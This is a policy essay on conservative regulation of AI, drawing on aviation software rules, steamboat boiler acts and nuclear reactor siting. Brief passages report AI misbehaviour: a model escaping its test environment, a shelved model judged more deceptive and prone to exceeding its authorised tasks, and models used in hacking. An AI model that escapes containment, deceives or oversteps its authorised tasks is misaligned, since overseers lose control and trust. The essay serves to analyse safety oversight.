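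Radar and emergency braking can work without AI, but they mainly prevent forward collisions, and one American study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several simple guards, each for a very narrow domain, such as slow traffic or open motorway, with a reliable detector to choose between them. It may be easier to change the vehicle's task. For example, a shuttle bus on an isolated track does not need sophisticated AI to recognise other traffic.

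### A worked example: cooling a chemical vessel

Suppose a chemical company wants a general-purpose language model to adjust the cooling of a reaction vessel. An ordinary controller already does this, but a language model could also read weather forecasts and operators' shift notes, which the company hopes will save energy.

The company uses an open-weight model, so no supplier can update it without warning. Every ten minutes, the model reads the sensor values, the forecast and the notes, and returns one number, the requested flow of cooling water. A conventional limiter allows only flows between 40 and 60 litres per second, and changes of no more than 2 litres per second at a time. Engineers have shown that the vessel stays below 80°C under these limits. The model has no internet connection. It can't send messages to operators, because a message could persuade someone to do what the limiter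 would have blocked.

A separate switch stops the reaction if the vessel reaches 90°C. The vessel could fail at 120°C. To check the margin, the engineers assume that the limiter has broken and that the model has turned the cooling off. If the vessel then heats up by 2 degrees a minute, and the reaction takes 5 minutes to stop after the switch operates, the temperature will peak at 100°C, leaving a margin of 20 degrees. The engineers would need a similar calculation for too much cooling, which can let unreacted chemicals build up.

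When an AI model controls only one valve, engineers can calculate the worst case it could cause and assume that it happens. This is a bounding assumption, like the assumed meltdown in the old reactor siting rule.

| | Fixed | Monitored | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, instructions and software version | Any change to the files; how often the limiter overrules the model | Which readings or notes would make it choose badly |
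| Task | One flow setting every ten minutes, within limits | Every flow requested and delivered | Whether it will keep outperforming the old controller |
| Environment | Sensors, chemical recipes and sources of text | Faulty sensors and gradual changes in readings | How it handles rare combinations of conditions |
| Safety function | Separate switch set at 90°C | Regular tests of the switch; number of shutdowns | Unforeseen events that disable several layers at once |

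Most of what remains unknown about the model affects how well it saves energy, not whether the vessel bursts. But safe limits alone don't justify using the model. As Adelard points out, a random number generator could be just as safe within them. The company would also have to show that the model is better than the controller it already has.

### General-purpose models and agents

The cooling example works because the company gave up nearly everything else the model can do. Most customers buy a general model because it can do many things. Its developer cannot define a domain for uses it doesn't know about, so each customer would have to define and enforce one. A hospital might buy a chatbot to summarise letters and then find that its staff were asking it about drug doses. A written policy against such questions would be much weaker than software that accepted only letters.

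Agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own, are harder to confine. An agent that books travel might need a browser, an email account and a payment card, which it could also use for many other things. Adelard doubts that anyone could identify every sequence of actions open to a fully autonomous system. A monitor could respond only after the system had entered an unsafe state, which may be too late if the agent has already deleted records or sent money.

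A regulator could require AI agents to have spending caps, a list of permitted websites and human approval for any irreversible action. Each restriction makes the agent safer but less useful. The agent must also be unable to bypass the restrictions. The model in the Hugging Face incident escaped its test environment, so specifying where a capable model may operate is not enough to keep it there.

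Approving each use separately can also miss dangers that arise across many uses. If thousands of companies rely on the same model, one flaw could affect them all at once. McDermid and colleagues imagine the booking systems for every form of transport failing together. They suggest that national AI regulators should watch for such risks and advise the regulators of particular industries. A maritime regulator, for example, would still decide whether a ship could use AI to plan its voyages.

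Deliberate misuse is the clearest gap in limits on use, because criminals do not seek approval before using a model. A rule about AI in power stations would not have stopped the hacker who used Claude and GPT-5.2 to break into companies. Limits on use mainly prevent accidents in organisations that a regulator can inspect and punish. If a model could help someone attack those organisations from outside, limits on access or training are also needed.

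### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The main legal form of this approach is the EU AI Act. Apart from its rules for general-purpose models, the Act attaches most of its duties to particular uses. Some AI systems count as high-risk because they are safety components of products such as machinery, lifts and medical devices, which already need outside checks under EU law. Others count because of their use in one of eight areas:

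- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring an operational design domain. A customer who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties. That partly solves the problem of models sold without a fixed purpose, although the customer may know much less about the model than its developer does.

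As a conservative rule, the Act is fairly weak. The provider writes the system's intended purpose and, in most of the eight areas, assesses its own compliance. The Act sets no general figure for how often a system may fail or how much it may control. An inspector could check whether a water company had considered the risks of letting AI run its pumps, but would not find a maximum flow or a required safety margin in the Act. Those numbers would have to come from technical standards or engineers who know the pumps.

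The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the eight areas and August 2027 for products. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Until the first of those dates, a European company can use AI to sort job applications without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although employment and data protection law still apply. A nuclear operator has less freedom because it must already justify its plant's safety to its own regulator.

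## Rules on how developers work

A regulator can also set rules on which tests a developer must run, who checks the results, what records the developer keeps and what it reports when something goes wrong. Such rules depend on process-based assurance, which is confidence based on how people built and checked a system rather than on a measured failure rate. Aviation has treated software this way since the 1980s because nobody could measure how often the most critical software would fail.

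### How aviation approves software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades each possible failure by the harm it would do. Its guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets a limit of about one in a billion flight hours for catastrophic failures, those that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft. A single fault must not be able to cause such a failure.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains one way to arrive at that number. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft. To expect none of these failures in the life of the fleet, engineers must limit each failure to about one occurrence in a billion hours.

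Engineers can estimate such rates for parts that wear out because they know how long similar parts last. Software doesn't wear out; its faults are present from the start and cause a failure whenever an input triggers them. Exhaustive tests of complex systems can be impossible or impractical, so the FAA lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance" instead, which must be more rigorous where a failure would be worse.

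The usual guideline for software is DO-178C. It sets objectives for planning, reviewing, testing and keeping records, and the number of objectives depends on the worst effect a failure could have:

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
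| Major | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

The rates apply to failures that affect the aircraft, not to the software itself. DO-178C expressly states that meeting the objectives for a level does not give the software any particular failure rate, as Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

Many of the objectives require that engineers be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At Level A, they write tests from the requirements and then measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the decisions in the code. Rushby notes that this also forces them to write detailed requirements and exposes code that implements no requirement. People independent of the development team must do some of the work.

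### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

If software fails at a steady rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 99% confident that the true rate is below one in a billion, engineers need a test so long that software with exactly that rate would get through it only 1% of the time:

e^(−T / 10^9) = 0.01, so T = 10^9 × ln 100 ≈ 4.6 billion hours

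Testing for 4.6 billion hours would take about 525,000 years with one copy of the software, or 525 years with a thousand copies. Testing for a billion hours, Bloomfield and Rushby's figure, would give only about 63% confidence. Daniels and Tudor take the 4.6 billion figure from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. They add that engineers must start again if the software fails during the test.

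In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a single copy of a program that met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would still take 114 years. They also asked whether engineers could predict the failure rate from the bugs they had already fixed. For one program, the predicted rate would reach the target only after 23 fixes, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

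Fixing bugs brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also calculated that if software has run for t₀ hours without a failure, an engineer with no prior opinion should give it a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. Confidence about the next million hours must therefore come from something other than the test.

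Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a good development process can support only modest claims about the resulting system. If a company has used the same method on n projects and all of them met the target, the expected chance that the next one will too is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. Reaching 99.9% would take 998 successes without a failure. These figures hold only if the next project is much like the earlier ones.

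Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, described by Daniels and Tudor, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. In a later analysis of the same data, three versions voting were still 5 to 9 times as reliable as one, a useful gain but far smaller than independent failures would give. An AI developer that uses one model to check another should expect a similarly limited gain, especially if both models learned from the same text.

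AI models can accumulate operating hours faster than aircraft because companies run so many copies. Ten million copies running continuously would reach 4.6 billion hours in 19 days. Those hours could give good estimates of common errors but little evidence about rare disasters, partly because the company would have to notice every failure and the count would restart with each new version. Many short runs can also miss a failure that one long run would reveal. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles leap days. If it started on March 1, 2016, it would run perfectly for 35,040 hours and then fail on February 29, 2020. And a jailbreak that nobody has found in a billion conversations can appear in thousands the day after somebody publishes it.

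### What carries over to AI

All of aviation's objectives are about whether the software is correct, so it is not obvious why meeting more of them should make failures rarer. Rushby explains the connection with a simple inequality:

chance of failure ≤ chance that the software has a fault × chance that faulty software fails

Nuclear regulators assume that the software has a fault, and they ask for enough random testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators instead assume that any fault will cause a failure, and they rely on careful development to make faults unlikely. Rushby suspects that this development process is weaker than its record suggests. He thinks Level A may leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault, and that heavy testing of whole aircraft provides much of the remaining safety.

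Every large neural network gives bad answers to some requests, so the chance that it has a fault is 1. The argument that supports Level A software therefore does not apply. Good development can still make faults less frequent and less harmful, or help a company find them sooner. But a regulator would need evidence of that from tests and use, and the limits on testing would apply to that evidence.

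Traceability doesn't work for AI either. An engineer can identify the lines of code that lower an aircraft's landing gear, but no AI developer can identify the weights that make a model refuse to help with a bomb and show that they cover every case. By aviation's standard, nearly everything in a trained model is code that can't be traced to a requirement.

Aviation regulators are trying to trace how a model was trained instead. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, and the company Daedalean, sets out a process with separate checks on the data, the training and the finished model. According to The Air Current, the industry's first standard for machine learning will cover only frozen models that learned from labelled examples, which excludes today's general-purpose language models. SAE International, one of the two bodies writing the standard, planned to publish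 it in June 2026, according to its slides (2025). In the same month, an American government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems.

AI companies could copy aviation's organisational habits more easily, because these don't require anyone to understand a model's weights. Companies can write down what a model must not do before testing it, record exactly which version they tested, and have people outside the development team repeat important checks. They can do more of each where a failure would be worse.

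But aviation's results may owe as much to its circumstances as to its rules. Rushby mentions thorough accident investigations, a small number of experienced companies with a culture of safety, and generations of aircraft 10 or 20 years apart. DO-178B, the previous version of the guideline, lasted from 1992 to 2012. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 less than three months later. An AI guideline that took 20 years to revise would be useless for most of that time.

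A careful process also can't make up for flawed requirements, which Nancy Leveson blamed for nearly all serious software accidents. When Rushby wrote, no crash in passenger service had been blamed on software, but he traced essentially all the lesser software failures to flawed requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, the software was following its design when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

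### Starting from the unwanted outcome

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that grew out of Leveson's work, is meant to find such problems. It starts with the outcomes that people want to avoid, not with the parts that might break. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
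2. They map who or what controls each part of the system, including people and teams, and what information comes back to them.
3. They take each control action and ask whether it could be dangerous if nobody took it, if somebody took it in the wrong situation, if it came at the wrong time, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon.
4. They work out what could cause each dangerous action.

For example, the switch that stops the reaction in a chemical vessel could fail to operate, or operate too late. An engineer who examined the parts one by one would probably think of both failures. But even with every part working, the switch could stop the reaction at a stage when stopping is dangerous, or let it restart before the vessel has cooled.

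The same scheme also covers managers' decisions. For example, a manager at an AI company might approve a release before the last test results arrive because nobody told the testers when the decision was due. This could happen even if the model, the tests and the manager were all working normally.

According to Mylius, AI companies' published policies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. He applied STPA to a published safety argument for frontier AI and concluded that it can identify causes of harm that unstructured discussion may miss. That is plausible, but nobody ran a workshop on the same system for comparison. The analysis also began with a ready-made list of hazards, so it doesn't answer critics who worry about unlisted ones. STPA seems better at finding new causes of known kinds of disaster.

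It also appears to take little staff time. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on service reliability. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### What the law now requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to have safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify, test for and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois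 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

In the EU, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models by signing a Code of Practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

Coverage under these laws depends mainly on a developer's training compute and revenue, whereas aviation rules depend on how bad a failure would be. A developer just below a threshold has none of these duties, even if its model controls something dangerous.

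Incident reports could matter more than the frameworks, because they let a regulator build up service experience across companies. The reporting deadline also matters. If something serious had gone wrong on the first day of Gemini 4 Carbon's 13-day limited release, a report could have met California's deadline and still arrived after the wider release. New York's deadline would have given officials about ten days to react before it.

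The American penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as one. New York's limit for a first violation is the same. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The EU's maximum of 3% of global turnover is a stronger deterrent.

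### Audits and safety cases

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine an entire AI company, including models that it uses only internally. The auditors would have access to confidential information, such as training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Because an audit can be out of date within days, their conclusions would state the conditions under which they hold and would lapse when those conditions changed.

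The proposal has four levels of assurance. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At these two levels, auditors still have to take some of the company's claims on trust. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. So unless the methods improve quickly, the first audits under the Illinois law will be better at catching careless mistakes than deliberate concealment.

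Developers usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest rules on conflicts of interest, other ways of paying auditors, and an official body to oversee them. Aviation has long had a similar conflict. Rushby explains that engineers approved by the FAA but employed by the manufacturers do much of the agency's software oversight. They know the systems better than an outsider could, and there are enough of them to do the work. He warns that outsourcing has weakened this arrangement, because some suppliers have no tradition of safety and use outside consultants for the oversight.

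A safety case requires more of a developer than an audit does, because the developer has to argue that its system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the way AI researchers have borrowed the idea from older industries. In those industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Most work on safety cases for frontier AI concentrates on the moment of release, when the developer tests a finished model and argues that the tests found nothing too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which engineers trust because of decisions they made throughout the design, with the tests before release forming only one part of the argument.

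The criticism is fair, but the comparison overstates what AI developers know. An engine designer knows which decisions make a blade stronger, while an AI developer often can't predict how a decision early in training will affect the finished model. One exception is filtering the training data, which O'Brien and colleagues found made it harder to teach models hazardous biology later. A safety case could use that kind of evidence, while a test at release might not detect the benefit of filtering at all.

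### Whether the rules bind

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would have scored 75% but the median score was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. Many promises, including some about pausing development, contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several companies judged their risk relative to their competitors',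 which would let the whole industry relax its standards together.

The scores depend on a benchmark that one of the reviewers helped write, and they measure only what companies promised in writing. A company could work more carefully than its framework requires. But the laws in California and New York rely on these frameworks, and inspectors can't enforce vague terms such as "as appropriate".

A clear promise may not last either. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision critics cite in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the commitment mattered most when keeping it would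 be expensive. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it lets developers revise their frameworks as long as they publish the new version with a justification.

The best evidence on the other side is that OpenAI stopped a major release because of its own standards, without any regulator ordering it. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

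The case is less reassuring because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The delay did OpenAI fairly little harm, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A harder test would be a company holding back a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous only to other people.

An outside reviewer with access to internal data can find problems that ordinary readers of a developer's report would probably miss. In November 2026 METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal data, reviewed the risk report that the company had issued in August. METR concluded that the report understated how much Anthropic's AI progress was accelerating. Days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future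 models. METR's review may or may not have influenced that decision. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR doesn't sell the models, but it is still far from a review whose evidence anyone can check.

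### The charge of rewarding paperwork

Critics of process rules say that companies learn to produce good documents instead of safe systems. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety". A Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in 2006 had all the paperwork it needed, but an independent review found that its safety case was worthless, as Rushby recounts. Brundage and colleagues likewise worry that AI audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

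The criticism is strongest against rules that only require a company to have a policy and follow it. Such a rule can penalize a company for missing its own ambitious target and spare one that promised almost nothing. The criticism is weaker against duties that produce information the company does not control. An incident report describes something that happened, and an auditor who interviews staff may hear things that no manager would have written down. Whistleblower protection also helps where documents are least reliable, because employees often know when a record is false.

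An aircraft can't carry passengers until its manufacturer has satisfied the regulator about its software. The American AI laws don't require this kind of approval. A developer in California can release a model after poor test results if it makes the required disclosures and follows its own framework. A process rule is conservative only if missing evidence stops the release, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous.

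A regulator could apply that principle by having inspectors check a few facts. They would check whether independent testers had the final version of the model, and for how long. They would also check whether the company responded to each serious problem the testers found, and whether someone outside the product team had the power to stop the release and saw the results in time. A company couldn't pass these checks by writing a better policy, but it could still pass with a dangerous model, because none of them measures what the model can do.

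## Whether boilers, reactors and aircraft were stable when their rules were written

An industry can have a settled design for its technology without understanding how it works or being able to list the ways it fails. American steamboats had a settled engine design long before anyone could explain why their boilers exploded. Critics of conservative rules for AI assume that engineers had all three advantages with boilers, reactors and aircraft, and that AI lacks them.

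### Steamboat boilers

Builders made high-pressure boilers before anyone properly understood how the boilers failed, according to Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022), a short history of pressure vessels. For decades, designers and operators learned mainly from accidents. Leveson (1994), in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, treats this as a precedent for using computers to control dangerous machinery.

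Between 1831 and 1836, researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test two popular explanations of boiler explosions, and disproved both. One was that water in a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then blew up. The other was that water pumped into an overheated boiler turned to steam so violently that the shell burst. The researchers blew up boilers in a quarry as part of their tests, and showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

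Few people on the rivers heard about the study. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, report that its separate edition ran to only 500 copies. Confusion about the causes of boiler explosions lasted through the 1840s, until the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the study.

Meanwhile, the boilers had hardly changed. By the end of the 1830s, one type of high-pressure engine had become standard on steamboats on the western rivers. A typical boiler was a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch plate. A boat might carry up to seven.

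Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, but the fires kept burning. As the water level fell, the fires heated metal that the water no longer covered and weakened it. People on the rivers knew that low water was linked to explosions, but they didn't know why.

### Three steamboat acts

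In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That July the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers, the first federal safety regulation. It required an inspector to make a "thorough examination" of the boiler every six months and state whether, in his opinion, it was sound and fit for use. The Act set no maximum pressure or minimum thickness and required no test.

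Inspectors earned nothing from the work except a five-dollar fee, paid by the boat's owner. Langlois and colleagues recount that many inspections were superficial or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little about a boiler's strength by looking at it. The Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. This seems a promising way to deal with a danger nobody understands, because it leaves the owner to work out how to prevent it. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

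One of the Act's few technical rules may even have made things worse. It required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down, but letting out steam also used up water that the stopped pump could not replace.

The U.S. Congress's second steamboat act, of August 1852, finally set a maximum working pressure, which was 110 psi for a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across and made of good iron at least a quarter of an inch thick. Builders already used these dimensions. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this standard, so a 48-inch boiler made of the same plate could run at about 96 psi.

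Inspectors also had to fill each boiler with water every year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit, or 165 psi for the standard boiler. Passing the test showed that the boiler could hold that pressure on that day, whatever the inspector believed about hydrogen. The test could reveal bad iron, a poor seam or a corroded plate without anyone having to predict which it would be.

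The 1852 Act stated no safety factor, but the boiler formula gives a rough estimate of the margin. If the iron tore at 50,000 psi and a riveted seam was 60% as strong as the plate, the standard boiler would burst at about 357 psi, a little more than three times its working limit.

Congress dealt with low water in a similar way. The water supply had to keep the level at least four inches above the flues, the tubes that carried hot gas through the boiler. Letting it fall below three inches was an offence, except in an unavoidable accident. Inspectors also licensed engineers, and could lock one safety valve so that the crew couldn't tamper with it. To write these rules, Congress needed to know only that boilers with too little water tended to explode.

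The rate of explosions was already falling before the Act. The yearly estimates by Langlois and colleagues average about 45 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 8 in 1848–52 and 2.4 in 1853–57. Langlois and colleagues project that if the earlier trend had continued without the Act, the 1853 rate would have been more than four times as high, which implies about 22 explosions that year instead of 5. By 1860 the gap was smaller, with about 10 explosions instead of 6.

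Regulation probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the projection can't show how much, because glass water gauges and pumps that worked while a boat was docked also became common around 1850. The researchers found no measurable effect of the 1838 Act. This makes the comparison more convincing, since the two laws covered much the same boats and differed mainly in whether inspectors had anything definite to check.

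Enforcement was still uneven. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, with a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,000 people. *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*, passed by the U.S. Congress in 1871, gave a national board of supervising inspectors the power to make rules that had the force of law once the Treasury Secretary approved them.

| Act | Limit on pressure | Check on the boiler | Inspectors |
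|---|---|---|---|
| 1838 | None | An opinion every six months | Named by federal judges, with fees from owners |
| 1852 | 110 psi for a standard boiler | Yearly water test at 1.5 times the working limit | Local inspectors under nine supervising inspectors |
| 1871 | A strain of one sixth of the plate's strength | The same water test, plus strength tests of the plates | The same system, under a national board |

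The 1871 Act set an explicit safety factor. Manufacturers had to stamp each plate with its tensile strength, and the steam could stress the plate to no more than a sixth of that. For a 42-inch boiler made of iron that tore at 50,000 psi, the limit was about 99 psi. The factor ignored the seam, so if the seam was 60% as strong as the plate, the real margin was about 3.6. Owners could raise the pressure by 20% if the lengthwise seams had two rows of rivets in drilled holes.

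The Act also set a maximum plate thickness of 0.26 inches for shells heated from the outside, presumably because heat passes slowly through thick iron and the outer surface can overheat. So even for a boiler, thicker plate was safer only within limits, which engineers had to learn.

Boilers are therefore a poor example of a technology that regulators understood before regulating it. The margin in the 1852 Act came from a standard design and a physical test. The sixfold factor came more than 30 years after the first federal safety law.

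### A pessimistic assumption about reactors

Nuclear regulators started with much better physics than the steamboat inspectors but hardly any experience. Their 1962 siting rule assumed a large release of radioactive material, whatever the cause. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, an Atomic Energy Commission report usually called TID-14844, supplied the numbers.

It assumed that an accident would release the following shares of the core's radioactive material into the containment building:

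- 100% of the noble gases, such as xenon and krypton
- 50% of the halogens, mainly iodine
- 1% of the solids

Half of the released iodine would stick to surfaces, leaving a quarter of the core's iodine in the air. The building would leak 0.1% of its contents per day.

Iodine-131 matters most for the thyroid dose. Producing one megawatt of heat takes about 3.1 × 10^16 fissions per second, and about 2.9% of fissions lead to iodine-131. Its half-life is only eight days, so after a few months of steady running, it decays as fast as the fuel produces it. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, the amount in the core levels off at:

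3,000 × 3.1 × 10^16 × 0.029 ≈ 2.7 × 10^18 decays per second

That is about 73 million curies, the unit of radioactivity regulators used. A quarter of it, about 18 million, would be in the building's air, and the building would leak about 18,000 curies on the first day.

The reactor's power sets a ceiling on the iodine in the fuel, so the calculation needs no list of failure modes.

The assumption about the building is much less reliable. If the building broke open, the 18 million curies of iodine in its air could escape quickly, and that is a thousand times the leak assumed for the first day. The worst possible harm was therefore far greater than the regulators planned for.

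### When the reactors grew

Reactor designs were not stable while these rules were in use. The reactor that opened at Dresden, Illinois, in 1960 produced about 200 megawatts of electricity. By the late 1960s, American utilities were ordering reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts, before anyone had run one that large.

A reactor five times as powerful contains about five times as much iodine, and the siting calculation accounted for this automatically. Utilities still wanted sites fairly close to cities, and the commission let them make up for the extra iodine with safety equipment, such as sprays and filters, as well as distance.

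The siting rule did not allow for the effect of a reactor's size on its containment building. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a reactor shuts down, at first with about 6 or 7% of full power, or around 200 megawatts in a 3,000-megawatt core. In the mid-1960s, regulators and their advisers realised that a large core that lost its cooling might melt through its vessel and then breach the containment. The rule's assumption about containment had seemed pessimistic for small reactors, but it was not pessimistic enough for large ones.

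The commission turned to preventing the meltdown, mainly with emergency cooling systems. In early tests on a small model in Idaho, much of the emergency water escaped without cooling the simulated core. After long public hearings, the commission adopted strict criteria at the end of 1973. The metal tubes around the fuel could get no hotter than 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, and oxidation could consume no more than 17% of their thickness.

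Applicants had to show this with deliberately pessimistic calculations. They assumed the reactor was running at 2% above its licensed power when the accident started, and that decay heat was 20% higher than the standard estimate. Years of experiments showed that these calculations were usually too pessimistic, and in 1988 the NRC allowed realistic ones if applicants also stated the uncertainty.

These criteria resemble the boiler formula more than the siting rule does, because they limited a measurable quantity and added a margin for uncertainty about the physics. Regulators mainly had in mind the sudden break of a very large cooling pipe, so the margins were widest for an accident they had already foreseen.

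### What Three Mile Island showed

In 1975 the NRC published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to calculate the probabilities of reactor accidents. The study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, examined two American plants and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It found that a small leak or an ordinary disturbance, combined with further failures, was more likely to melt a core than a large pipe break.

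Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the probabilities were much less certain than the study implied, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) retells the sociologist Charles Perrow's account of the accident. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water to the cooling system. Someone had left the backup valves closed, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve malfunctioned, and its indicator light misled the operators. Downer writes that this valve failed to open, but official investigators found that it opened and then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they cut back the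 emergency cooling.

Each of these faults was unremarkable in itself. Perrow argues that a plant with millions of interacting parts has so many possible combinations of minor faults that some disastrous ones are almost bound to occur, and that nobody can identify them in advance. The emergency cooling equipment could have protected the core if the operators had left it running. The design rules made far too little allowance for how operators would respond to confusing information.

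WASH-1400 deserves some credit for identifying small leaks and human error as important. But its probabilities were a poor basis for confidence, and regulators had not changed their priorities enough to prevent the accident.

The old siting assumption held up better. About half the core melted, but the containment building stayed intact, and only about 15 curies of iodine-131 escaped. Most of the rest stayed in water or inside the building. The siting calculation would have assumed a first-day leak more than 1,000 times as large. The assumption that the building would stay tight failed at Fukushima in 2011. A tsunami disabled backup generators that engineers had treated as independent, three cores melted, and much more radioactive material escaped.

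### Why airliners became reliable

Regulators of airliners and reactors must both show that a complex machine will almost never fail. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that only the aviation regulators can know this, and that they know it for a different reason from the one they give.

In theory, regulators test the parts of a new aircraft and multiply the failure probabilities of parts they treat as independent, such as two engines. No test can run long enough to check the final figure, so confidence in it depends on how well the tests and the mathematics represent real flight.

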